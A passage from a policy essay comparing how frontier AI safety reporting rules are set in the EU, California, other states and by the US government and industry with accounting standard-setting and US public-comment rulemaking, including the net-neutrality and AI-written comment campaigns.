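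One change in the third draft shows why such a record would be useful. The experts moved some risks, including large-scale illegal discrimination, from the list developers had to assess to a list they could merely consider. Several members of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act protested. The providers may have persuaded the experts, or the experts may have decided for themselves that the Act did not require the longer list. Researchers cannot test this with Bamber and McMeeking's method of tracing each request into the final text, because the Commission did not publish the comments on the drafts. Meta later refused to sign the code, so it evidently did not get everything it wanted.

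### California's law and the rules inside companies

California's reporting duties came from its legislature. After vetoing a stricter bill in 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of academics for advice on frontier AI. They published a draft report in March 2025, took comments for three weeks and issued the final version in June. In July Senator Scott Wiener added reporting duties to SB 53, a bill already before the legislature. The bill passed in mid-September.

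Anyone could write to the committees that considered the bill. The committees' published analyses list supporters and opponents by name but do not include their full letters. The advocacy groups Encode AI, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project sponsored the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade association, opposed it. Anthropic endorsed it a few days before the final vote. OpenAI wrote to the governor in August, asking California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU code or a testing agreement with the federal government.

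In the invented example of five developers and 10,000 users, all the developers opposed the rule. In California, one developer supported the bill, another asked the governor for a way to comply through other commitments, and trade associations made much of the public case against the bill. A developer that already publishes most of what a rule requires loses little from the rule, and may gain if its rivals have to publish the same information. The advocacy groups were also far more active than Sutton's model predicts for people with little money at stake, perhaps because their staff and donors aim to influence AI policy.

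*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, describes how SB 53 relies on developers to design their own ways of managing risk and to disclose the evidence behind them. The law also gives public bodies power to check what developers say. According to the report, early rules may entrench bad policy, but late ones may leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma for policymakers by producing evidence for later rules.

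This design leaves the public with little to comment on. Each large developer writes a framework that sets out how it tests for catastrophic risks and at what point it acts on the results. The framework does much of what an accounting standard does, but the developer does not have to publish a draft or consult anyone. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. This duty to give reasons falls on the preparer and applies after the decision.

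Developers report serious incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers. The department must consider input from stakeholders, and the law lists academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies as examples. Consumer groups and other people who might rely on the reports are not listed, but the department can still ask them.

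Ziosi and colleagues list some of the early choices facing California, such as how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incoming incident reports. An accounting board would consult on questions like these before settling them, and the answers may affect what readers learn more than the law's wording does.

The report also discloses where its writers went next. One now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the governor's academic group, has joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. These moves show how few people have the expertise and how quickly the regulated companies can hire them, though they don't suggest that the advice was slanted. An AI standard setter that recruited only experts would have trouble keeping its members independent for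 long, whatever its rules on comment letters.

### New York and Illinois

SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, according to Ziosi and colleagues. New York's RAISE Act leaves more room for consultation because it creates an office that can write rules within the state's Department of Financial Services, which already regulates banks and insurers. Under the state's general rulemaking law, an agency must normally allow at least 60 days for comment on a proposed rule. It must then publish an assessment of the comments, including its reasons for rejecting any significant alternative that commenters suggested.

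If an Illinois agency writes rules under that state's law, the public ordinarily has at least 45 days to comment. The agency must then submit the rule and its evaluation of the comments to a joint committee of legislators, which can object. The committee's review resembles the DPOC's review of the IASB, except that the legislators do not belong to the organisation that wrote the rule and may object to its substance.

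These periods are much shorter than the IASB's 120 days, but the duty to answer comments has more force. A court can strike down a state rule if the agency ignored the procedure, whereas an accounting standard stays valid even if the DPOC finds that the IASB broke its own rules. However, a frontier developer can afford a court case far more easily than a university researcher can, so in practice the right to sue may protect developers more than anyone else.

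### A consultation paper in Australia and evidence in Britain

Australia began at an earlier stage, with a paper that resembles a discussion paper more than an exposure draft. In September 2026 the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) published *Getting it right*, a consultation paper on building AI infrastructure, to seek views on the future of AI training and large data centres in the country. This is an open consultation on a major AI policy, but it is about infrastructure and should not be counted as a consultation on safety reports.

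iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reports that the Australian government has since proposed an AI safety regulator, after an AI agent accessed a data portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. A consultation on safety rules could follow. A proposal made soon after an incident is likely to move quickly. If the government uses the infrastructure paper as evidence of what the public wants, it will be relying on answers to a different question.

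*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the witnesses who appeared and the written evidence that the committee published. The committee cannot make rules, but it has left a better public record than some of the bodies that do. The report's chapters cover questions a standard for AI safety reports would have to settle, including safety evidence before release, independent verification of safety claims and compulsory incident reporting. The government normally replies to such a report within about two months, so those who gave evidence can expect at least some reasons.

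Anyone who later drafts a British reporting rule could start from this evidence. Unlike letters to accounting boards, however, it does not respond to a draft text. The witnesses were discussing what the law should cover in general, which limits the evidence because a developer can sincerely support "incident reporting" and still oppose every workable definition of an incident.

### A framework that only some could read

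The US government has consulted openly on AI before. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that developers training the largest models report quarterly on their training plans, security and safety test results. It gave the public 30 days to comment and published the letters online. The department never adopted the rule, because President Trump revoked the executive order it was based on in January 2025. A few weeks later the new administration asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan, a general statement of policy. It received more than 10,000 comments and published them.

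The administration was less open about the voluntary framework that followed an executive order of 2 June 2026, and kept its text confidential. The framework gives the government early access to frontier models so that it can review them before wider release. In September, the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), asked the president to publish the text. Twenty-eight organisations signed the letter, with ARI and the Center for Democracy and Technology signing first.

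The signatories are unusually varied. They include the free-market groups Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, the left-leaning Center for American Progress, associations of voice actors and autistic women, and two consumer organisations, but no frontier developer. Consumer associations were absent from the British accounting consultations that Gilfedder and O hOgartaigh studied, so people outside the industry seem better organised on AI than on accounting. But signing a joint letter takes an organisation perhaps an hour, and this one asked for a document to be released. Analysing that document paragraph by paragraph would take far more work, and some of the 28 signatories might not do it.

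The groups wanted the government to publish the standards, the requirements and how the process works, but accepted that it might have to withhold some parts for national security. They also argued that sharing a framework only with the largest AI companies could help those companies capture the regulator and put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. Small developers that cannot read the rules do not know what they will have to prove about their next models.

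### The accord and the companies' own standards

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The vice president said that day that the administration preferred to work with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Trump published the two-page text, already signed, on his social network.

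Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that the accord asks for:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
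4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

The structure resembles that of financial reporting, where a listed company also has internal controls, an internal audit team, an outside auditor and an audit committee. But an outside auditor checks a financial statement against standards that somebody else wrote, and the accord contains no such standards.

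The dates agreed on 3 December 2026 make the gap clearer. Under the timetable reported in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December. It is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date.

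Each company writes its own standards and hires its auditors a month before those standards are due. An auditor can then judge whether a developer did what it had promised, but not whether the promise was good enough. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The January deadline falls 124 days after the signing of the accord, which is almost exactly the time the IASB allows for comments on one exposure draft.

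The first item on the December list could still be useful to outsiders. A company that publicly announces its timetable has in effect published a work plan, and people could write to the company before the standards take effect. But they would have only a month, and the company would have no duty to read their comments, which nobody else would see.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not say who may act as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. For example, a firm might assess controls it had helped to design. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments, so stricter qualifications would be good for its business, but the criticism can be checked against the accord's text and appears to be correct.

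Desai also mentions that the accountants' institute, whose part-time committee set American accounting standards before FASB, now has an AI product with the certification company AIUC. The product combines an established type of audit of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Commercial assurance firms may therefore end up defining what counts as a good safety audit simply because they are the first to sell one.

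A White House task force could still add public consultation. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to advise on how the government should handle AI, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). It asked a presidential council of science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biological risks, and the control and accountability of models, and it promised to engage with frontier developers throughout. Its chair, Jay Clayton, ran the SEC, which oversees FASB, from 2017 to 2020. But the 120 days end around 12 February, nearly two weeks after the companies' own standards are due, so any outsider who wants stricter standards will be asking six companies to replace ones they have just put into practice.

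### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Three of the signatories, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, are planning something more ambitious, an AI standards body. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry-funded organisation that regulates American brokers. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were working on the idea together, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported, from people familiar with the matter, that the companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to start by the end of the year or early in 2027.

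Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a body tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Its rules would cover how developers test models before release and report safety incidents, and who qualifies as an outside auditor, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. These rules would determine most of what an AI safety report contains and who checks it. By early December the companies had apparently not announced a launch or any public consultation on the rules.

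The three companies first wanted federal oversight. 李 (2026), in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a Chinese summary of The Information's report, reports that the White House drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia objected. The White House then told the three developers to reach agreement within the industry before the government became more involved. Lobbying by other companies therefore partly caused the lack of oversight, and it would be unfair to blame only the three that are setting up the authority.

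Several decisions that an accounting board would put out for comment were still open when the report appeared. The working group had not settled whether the authority should test models itself or how it would divide the work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that already tests some of them. Membership was undecided too. Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to be included in the first round of assessments, but the authority would write the criteria that could bring them in later. They might then have to follow rules that their main competitors had written.

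The working group had also discussed candidates for the top posts, including Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded the independent evaluation group METR. Some people on the list had not yet been approached. Distinguished outsiders could give the authority some independence, particularly if the companies that chose them could not dismiss them. At FASB, who appointed the trustees mattered as much to protecting the board as its consultations did.

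FINRA is a surprising model for a body with no government oversight, because it generally has to file proposed rule changes with the SEC. The SEC publishes each proposal, takes public comments and decides whether to approve it. Without the SEC, the new authority would have neither a supervisor nor a compulsory public comment period. It could adopt a comment period voluntarily, as FASB and the IASB did.

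The authority would have a legal reason to adopt an open procedure. A 2004 federal law reduces the antitrust damages that a standards organisation may face if its procedures provide for openness, a balance of interests and due process. The protection does not cover the companies that take part, so it would not solve the whole problem for frontier developers, who have named antitrust law as the biggest obstacle to working together on safety.

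### The case for developer-led standards

Even the critics accept that developers know the most about the subject. ARI's plan for federal regulation, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, says that developers have the deepest technical expertise, and Ziosi and colleagues assume the same about California. Someone who has never trained a frontier model may ask for an expensive test that reveals nothing, and a developer's engineers would notice this at once. In accounting too, companies' warnings about unintended consequences have been among the most useful results of consultation.

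The cost of testing strengthens the argument. Hassabis wrote that industry would probably have to provide most of the funding, to attract first-rate technical staff and pay for the computing power that large-scale testing requires. According to 李, some members of the working group doubted that CAISI had the resources to test increasingly complex models. A public body that cannot afford to run the relevant tests might write standards that nobody can apply.

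American accounting also offers a precedent. In O'Reilly's account, its standards began when the profession selected the best practices already in use. Hassabis's proposal follows a similar order. Developers would at first volunteer to submit models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the process had proved effective, submission would become a condition of releasing a model in the United States. Like a field test, starting with volunteers lets a new body find its mistakes before they have the force of law.

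The European code went from its opening meeting to a final text in just over nine months, with three drafts and nearly 1,000 participants. The planned authority may take half that time just to be set up. This weakens the argument that developers should agree on the text themselves because they are faster. They are certainly faster than the IASB, which took more than five years over the last stages of its standard on regulated prices, but Europe's experience suggests that consultation adds only months and that a standard setter can recover some of them by keeping comment periods short.

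Developers have also asked for comments voluntarily. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, is inviting outside experts and organisations to comment by 21 December 2026 on its framework for jailbreaks, the tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards. It will review the feedback with its members and include what it considers relevant in a new version. This is better than publishing a finished text, but the companies with most to lose from a strict framework will help to judge the criticism of it.

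### The case against

Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez wrote that the dispute is over who writes the rules, who may take part and whose interests the rules protect. Cohere competes with those companies and would prefer not to follow their rules, but a rival's self-interest can be useful in a consultation. Cohere has the expertise to notice a requirement that only the largest companies could afford, and a motive to say so, which ordinary users of AI safety reports mostly lack.

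Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy give a more detailed critique in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was chief AI adviser at the federal agency for measurement and standards. They wrote in July 2026, when the proposals still assumed government supervision, and thought a FINRA-style body under the SEC could be reasonable. They objected to its design, and most of their objections apply more strongly to a body that the SEC doesn't supervise.

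Their closest comparison for companies that fund their own evaluators is the credit-rating industry before 2008, when issuers of securities paid the agencies that rated them. FINRA guards against industry capture by having more public governors than industry governors. The three warn that even this can fail as the public governors acquire conflicts of interest. They also doubt that allies in Brussels, London, Seoul or Tokyo would accept an industry-funded American body as a judge of international standards.

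They propose to separate three jobs: writing the specifications that define "safe" and "tested", building the testing equipment, and running the evaluations. Developers could pay for the shared equipment, but no money from an AI company should influence the specifications. This division answers part of Hassabis's case rather well, because computing power for tests is expensive and writing a standard is comparatively cheap.

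A complete ban on industry money for specifications may be stricter than necessary. Companies also fund FASB, but through a compulsory fee that they cannot withhold when they dislike a standard. The most important factor is whether a company can threaten to stop paying. However, critics who funded the IASB's parent foundation were more likely to succeed than other critics, which weakly supports a complete ban.

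*AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) focuses less on money than on who takes part in the decisions. Mackenzie Austin objects that a few executives and officials are settling questions of great public importance in private meetings. Austin argues that FINRA works because the SEC backs it, and that the developers' planned authority has no equivalent backing. Austin says any better arrangement would have to be representative, transparent and accountable.

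Austin also objects to the government's position. The accord appears to approve the companies' regular meetings on standards, which might otherwise raise antitrust problems. Yet the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law, sits on the task force that deals with these companies, and the FTC is investigating several of them. The administration could tolerate the standards it likes and threaten the companies over those it doesn't. Developers might then leave a useful disclosure out of their standards because officials would dislike it, and the reason wouldn't appear in any comment record.

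Austin argues that the public disagrees with this way of governing AI, citing a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. The poll is good evidence that people want someone other than the developers to set the standards, but little evidence of what they would put in a safety report or how they would like to be consulted. Few of these supporters are likely to read an exposure draft, so a standard setter would still need another way to find out what they want to know.

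李 quotes a person familiar with the Frontier Model Forum's work who doubts that another body would solve much. Companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about a risk by founding an organisation. This criticism resembles Fogarty's view of accounting consultation as a display that keeps critics taking part. The number of organisations is growing. Besides the forum and the planned authority, OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* backs the Appia Foundation, which will write open specifications for outside assessors. A developer can send staff to all of these, but a university department that wants to comment on AI reporting has to work out which ones will matter, and it may choose wrongly.

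ARI proposes a compromise in which developers would have real input into standards but not the final decision, arguing that "input is different from authorship". A federal regulator would write minimum standards for the safety frameworks of a handful of well-funded developers and revise them on a fixed cycle. The regulator would consider what a developer had already shown to be feasible, but could require more. Revisions could change the technical requirements as methods improved, but could not lower the public's margin of safety.

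The regulator would draw on four sources for each revision: developers' published commitments and research, CAISI's technical analysis, independent safety research, and the findings of government examiners. All four are expert sources, and the first three would favour whoever can publish research on frontier models. None of the four represents people who read the reports to make decisions, such as hospital staff buying an AI system or local officials planning for emergencies. A federal agency would normally have to invite their comments before making a binding rule. It would probably also have to ask them directly, since few would answer an invitation in the official gazette.

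## How other regulators deal with one-sided or fake comment records

US federal agencies consult the public much as FASB does. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency generally has to publish a proposed rule, accept comments from anyone, consider them and explain the final rule. Agencies finish more than 3,000 rules a year, so researchers have far more cases to study than in accounting. To correct one-sided comment records, regulators have also tried several remedies that FASB and the IASB use little or not at all.

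### Business influence on US rules

Yackee and Yackee's *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006) examined almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001, and compared what commenters wanted with how the rules changed. Only comments from businesses influenced the final rules, and businesses had more influence when they submitted a larger share of the comments.

This is compatible with the similar success rates in the accounting studies, since businesses may simply have made more requests.

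*Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) examined 90 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules on toxic substances. Regulated firms sent the vast majority of the detailed comments, according to *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms* in The Regulatory Review. The agency had to answer those comments to satisfy the courts, so the right to sue gave extra weight to commenters who could write at length.

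The largest study covers the rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues (2024), in *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking*, collected 264,709 comments sent to seven financial regulators and matched 52,672 of them to organisations whose wealth they could measure. About 12% of commercial banks had commented at least once, compared with 2% of credit unions and 0.2% of other non-profits. Organisations that commented were richer than others of the same type that did not.

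They measured a comment's success by counting the words in phrases of ten or more words that appeared in both the comment and the final rule, but not in the proposal. Richer companies scored higher, mostly because their comments contained more technical terms and legal citations. Each additional citation was associated with about 14 more of these shared words in the final rule. Campaign donations explained little of the difference, and organisations with more members did no better than those with fewer.

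This measure can overstate a commenter's influence. The final rule includes the agency's explanation, so an agency that quotes a bank's argument to reject it raises the bank's score. Long comments also have more phrases to match. Still, one of the five highest scores went to Occupy the SEC, a volunteer group that found a loophole in a draft rule and persuaded the SEC to close it. Expertise seems to matter more than money itself, though expertise usually has to be paid for.

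Other researchers disagree about how much a commenter's wealth matters. Carpenter and colleagues cite a 2019 study that found the SEC was more likely to name organisations that spent more on lobbying, and a 2020 study of thousands of SEC comments that found resources made no apparent difference. Maraam Dwidar, interviewed in the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, found that agencies change rules in response to interest groups, especially coalitions of different kinds of organisation. A charity with fewer lawyers than a bank might therefore have more influence if it joined with different kinds of organisation than if it collected more signatures.

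### Paying public-interest groups to take part

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which sets the prices that private electricity and gas companies may charge, has a programme that pays groups representing customers for their work on its cases. It works like this:

1. The group files a notice that it intends to claim, and shows that paying its own way would cause significant financial hardship.
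2. It takes part in the case at its own expense.
3. After the decision, it submits a bill for its hours and costs.
4. The commission decides whether the group made a substantial contribution to the decision, and approves payment at market rates for that work.
5. The utility pays, and recovers the money from its customers.

In 2025, for example, Pacific Gas and Electric asked to raise the limits on what it could recover for connecting customers to the grid. The commission refused the amounts requested and allowed smaller increases of $456 million for 2025 and about $1 billion for 2026, according to the CPUC's ruling on a participant's claim for costs. Paid groups don't deserve credit for the whole reduction, because a state office that represents customers also argues in the commission's cases. But with sums this large, even a small change won by a group could save customers enough to cover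 its fee.

The main practical problem is delay. State law gives the commission 75 days to rule on a claim, unless it orders an audit. But the CPUC's *Intervenor Compensation Requests* (2026), a list dated 1 June, shows claims from October 2024 still with the staff, including one for $91,725 from the Center for Biological Diversity. The Green Power Institute had been waiting since December 2024 for a decision on its claim for $403,164. Most small charities lack the savings to finance a case for two or three years without knowing whether they will be paid.

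California's insurance regulator runs a separate programme, which in 2025 paid $1.43 million, or about 97% of all the money it awarded, to one organisation, Consumer Watchdog (Araullo, *Consumer Watchdog received 97% of California intervenor fees in 2025, data shows*). The insurance commissioner, Ricardo Lara, has proposed changes to spread the money more widely, citing concerns about delay and a few recurring participants. Consumer Watchdog replied that the 2025 payments covered work going back to 2021, including 14 cases in which the commissioner had held up payment (Insurance Journal's *Consumer Group Got $1.4M Intervening in California Rate Filings, CDI Says* (2026) reports both sides). The 2025 total may therefore exaggerate how much of the money usually goes to one group, but a programme that rewards experience will tend to pay the same experts repeatedly.

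It is harder to say whether payment changes decisions. The Environmental Defense Fund's *How Intervenor Compensation Strengthens Utility Decision-Making* draws on surveys, interviews and focus groups with people who develop or run such programmes. They can explain what makes a programme workable, but their opinion that it helps does not test whether it changes decisions. The best indirect support comes from Carpenter and colleagues, who suggest subsidising the legal and technical help that poorer organisations lack. If expertise is what changes decisions, this should work better than paying people simply to attend.

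### Letting commenters answer each other

When all comments are due at the same time, nobody can challenge what the others wrote. If a company claims that a rule would cost $20 million, that claim may go unanswered. Some regulators therefore hold a second round, in which people reply to the first set of comments.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and internet companies, routinely follows a first round of comments with a round of replies. In 2017 it proposed to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. It took first comments until 17 July and replies until 30 August. In a reply round, people respond to each other's evidence about the same proposal, whereas re-exposure at an accounting board asks for comments on a revised one.

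California's utility regulator uses a narrower version at the end of a case. Parties have 20 days to comment on a proposed decision and five more days to reply. A reply is limited to five pages and may only point out where another party has misstated the law, the facts or the record. These limits help small groups, which can correct one false figure in an afternoon but could not write a second full submission.

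An open-ended reply round may well favour the largest companies, which can afford to answer everyone. It also gives people a reason to save their best evidence for the second round, when nobody can respond to it. A regulator can reduce this problem by refusing new evidence in replies, as California in effect does. There is little good evidence on whether reply rounds change decisions. The main argument for them is that a regulator should not rely on a disputed number that only one side has had a chance to discuss.

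### Putting private meetings on the record

The FCC lets companies lobby its commissioners and staff privately about most pending rules, but they must file a public memo within two business days of each meeting or call. The memo must list everyone present and summarise the facts and arguments presented. Because the companies write the memos, the agency does not have to write up hundreds of meetings. Most lobbying has to stop about a week before a public vote, which gives others some protection against last-minute arguments they cannot answer.

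In the summer of 2010, FCC staff held closed talks on net neutrality with AT&T, Verizon, Google and others. Outsiders could learn who had attended, and advocacy groups used that information to protest at being left out. At the time, people who met with staff did not need to file a memo if they had said nothing new. The FCC removed that exception in 2011 because those people decided for themselves what counted as new.

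Meeting records can also show who never got a meeting. When the Federal Reserve wrote its rule on debit card fees, its officials held several individual meetings with Bank of America, JP Morgan and Wells Fargo. Carpenter and colleagues report that the officials held no individual meetings with small banks, although small banks had warned that the rule would hurt them despite their exemption. The officials did not adopt the protection that the small banks' association had asked for, and nobody can tell whether more meetings would have changed that.

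The White House budget office reviews major rules before agencies issue them, and publishes a log of its meetings with outsiders. Rules discussed in such meetings were 29% more likely to change than others, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms that Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway*. That figure alone is weak evidence that the meetings caused the changes, because people ask for meetings about contested rules, which are likely to change anyway. Haeder and Yackee (2015) tried to allow for this in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, a study of more than 1,500 rules. They found more change when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public-interest groups did, so business groups evidently had more influence even though the meetings were published.

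Disclosure also tends to start too late. Yackee (2012), in *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying*, argues that interest groups often have most influence before an agency proposes anything, when they can shape the text or keep a subject off the agenda. A disclosure rule that begins with the published draft does not cover lobbying at that stage.

### Disclosing who paid

A regulator is likely to trust a company's argument more when a charity or a university makes it too. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021), in *Hall of Mirrors*, tested whether companies' donations affect this kind of support. They linked comments on US federal rules from 2003 to 2016 with the tax records of large companies' charitable foundations, and found three patterns:

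- A non-profit was 76% more likely to comment on the same rule as a company if the company's foundation had given it money in the preceding year.
- Its comment then resembled the company's more closely than other comments on the rule did, and more closely than the same pair's comments at other times.
- When a recent recipient had also commented, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's own comment.

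About 10% of the average company's comments had such a companion. The most persuasive evidence compares the same pair at different times, which rules out the explanation that companies simply fund groups that always agree with them. It does not prove that the money bought the letters, because a company might give to a charity just when a subject comes up on which they happen to agree. But Bertrand and colleagues point out that even honest letters can mislead a regulator who does not know about the money, since the regulator hears from funded allies and not from equally honest critics who received no funding.

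When the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration proposed limits in 2013 on silica, a dust that scars the lungs, it asked people who submitted research to say who had funded it and whether the funder could review the results before publication. The request was voluntary, and the agency promised to consider studies submitted without this information. A group of senators still objected that the request could discourage people from commenting. The case shows that an agency can ask for such disclosures, but it provides little evidence about whether the answers improved the rule.

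A narrowly worded question about funding can miss relevant support. The Coca-Cola Foundation once gave $1 million to an association of children's dentists, officially without conditions. The association had called soft drinks a significant factor in tooth decay, but later called the evidence unclear. If a regulator asked only "who paid for this letter?", the association could truthfully answer that nobody had. A better question would cover all substantial support in the past two or three years from anyone the rule affects. Answering would take a few minutes for a charity that already publishes its donors, but a charity whose donors expect privacy may decide not to comment.

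### Eighteen million fake comments

None of these remedies deals with comments filed under invented names or the names of real people who did not write them. The FCC's 2017 consultation on net neutrality drew more than 22 million comments, then a record. The New York Attorney General's office concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel 2021).

Broadband for America, a group funded by internet providers, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million of the fake comments, all in favour of repeal. It hired marketing firms that were supposed to attract real people with gift cards and prize draws and ask them to sign. Nearly all the firms made up the responses instead, according to the investigators' report as quoted in Common Dreams' *New York AG Reveals Telecom Giants Funded Secret Campaign* (2021). Many of the invented responses used real people's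 names. US senators Jeff Merkley and Pat Toomey found comments in their own names expressing views they did not hold.

The investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies had "direct knowledge of fraud" and concluded that they had not broken New York law (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *N.Y. Attorney General* (2021)). But in 2023 three of the marketing firms agreed to pay $615,000 in penalties, which Techdirt's *NY AG Doles Out Wrist Slap Fine To Companies That Helped Telecom* (2023) dismissed as a slap on the wrist. A company that wants to appear to have public support can thus leave the dishonest work to a contractor and avoid asking questions.

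Most of the other fakes supported net neutrality. The investigators traced 7.7 million of them to a single college student, who had used software to generate names and addresses. That was nearly as many as an industry campaign had produced at a cost of millions of dollars.

### Letters written with AI

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution around Los Angeles, voted 7–5 to reject a plan to charge fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. The board usually receives fewer than half a dozen comments on a proposal, but it received more than 20,000 emails opposing this one. They came through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI tools for writing individual letters instead of copies of one text, according to *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times report republished by Government Technology.

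The district's security staff wrote to a small sample of the supposed senders. Five replied. Two confirmed their messages, and three knew nothing about them. This is alarming, but five replies are too few to estimate how many of the other 20,000 letters were unauthorised. Even if the five were a random sample, the share could plausibly be anywhere between 15% and 95%. CiviClick's chief executive said that the campaign had contacted more than half a million people, which could produce 20,000 genuine responses. It is also unclear how the campaign used AI. Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that advocates have asked prosecutors to investigate.

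Insiders thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the vote. The headline on the republished report claims more than the evidence supports, because a federal prosecutor had also threatened to sue the district and some 250 people joined the meeting, many of them worried about costs. Still, two changed votes would have reversed the result. Environmental campaigners say that a similar campaign used CiviClick to support a gas pipeline in North Carolina, and that another in the San Francisco Bay Area is using a rival AI platform.

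### Why counting letters invites abuse

Broadband for America paid about 50 cents for each of its fake comments. In the invented example of five developers and 10,000 users, one careful letter cost a developer $20,000, which would buy about 40,000 fake comments at that price. The fakes add nothing after the first if the regulator judges arguments, so they are worth buying only if it counts comments as votes.

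Marcum and Paine (2026) point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that US law does not require agencies to consider the number of comments. But journalists and politicians pay attention to it. Until September 2026, anybody who attached a file to a comment on regulations.gov, the main federal website for comments, could say that it represented up to 999,999 people, and the site added that number to the published total. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, tested this on a land management proposal and raised its count from 310 to over a million in a day. Reporters had cited about 500,000 comments on a federal grants proposal, but the site shows 164,654 posted comments. A maintenance order for one model of Airbus still shows 656,575 comments received and four posted.

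Even when all the letters are genuine, counting them is a poor way to measure public opinion. In *Public Pressure*, Judge-Lord found that most commenters supported draft rules under President Obama and opposed them under President Trump. This reflected the political leaning of the organisations that run letter campaigns, rather than an equally large shift in public opinion. A regulator would learn more about what the public thinks from a survey of 1,000 randomly chosen people than from a million letters.

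Mass letters can still inform an agency. A sudden flood of them shows that people care about the issue, and a few may describe an effect that the agency's staff had missed. Free Press' *Pro-Democracy Groups and Leaders Urge Federal Agencies Not to Silence Public* warned against treating genuine campaigns like fraud, since signing a prepared letter is the only way many people will ever take part.

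### Official advice on mass comments

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, addressed the problem in 2021. ACUS's *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021) treats the three kinds separately, because a million identical letters may all be genuine and one well-argued letter may carry a stolen name. Its main suggestions are practical:

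- Use software to group identical or nearly identical comments, and encourage campaigns to file one letter with many signatures.
- Consider a test such as reCAPTCHA, which asks visitors to prove they are human.
- Help people whose names someone has used without permission.
- Tell the public which kinds of comment would be most useful.

The EPA may post one letter to represent thousands of copies. That is why it posted only 2,095 of the 121,798 comments it received on its recent proposal on protected waters. Readers can still see the argument and roughly how many people signed it.

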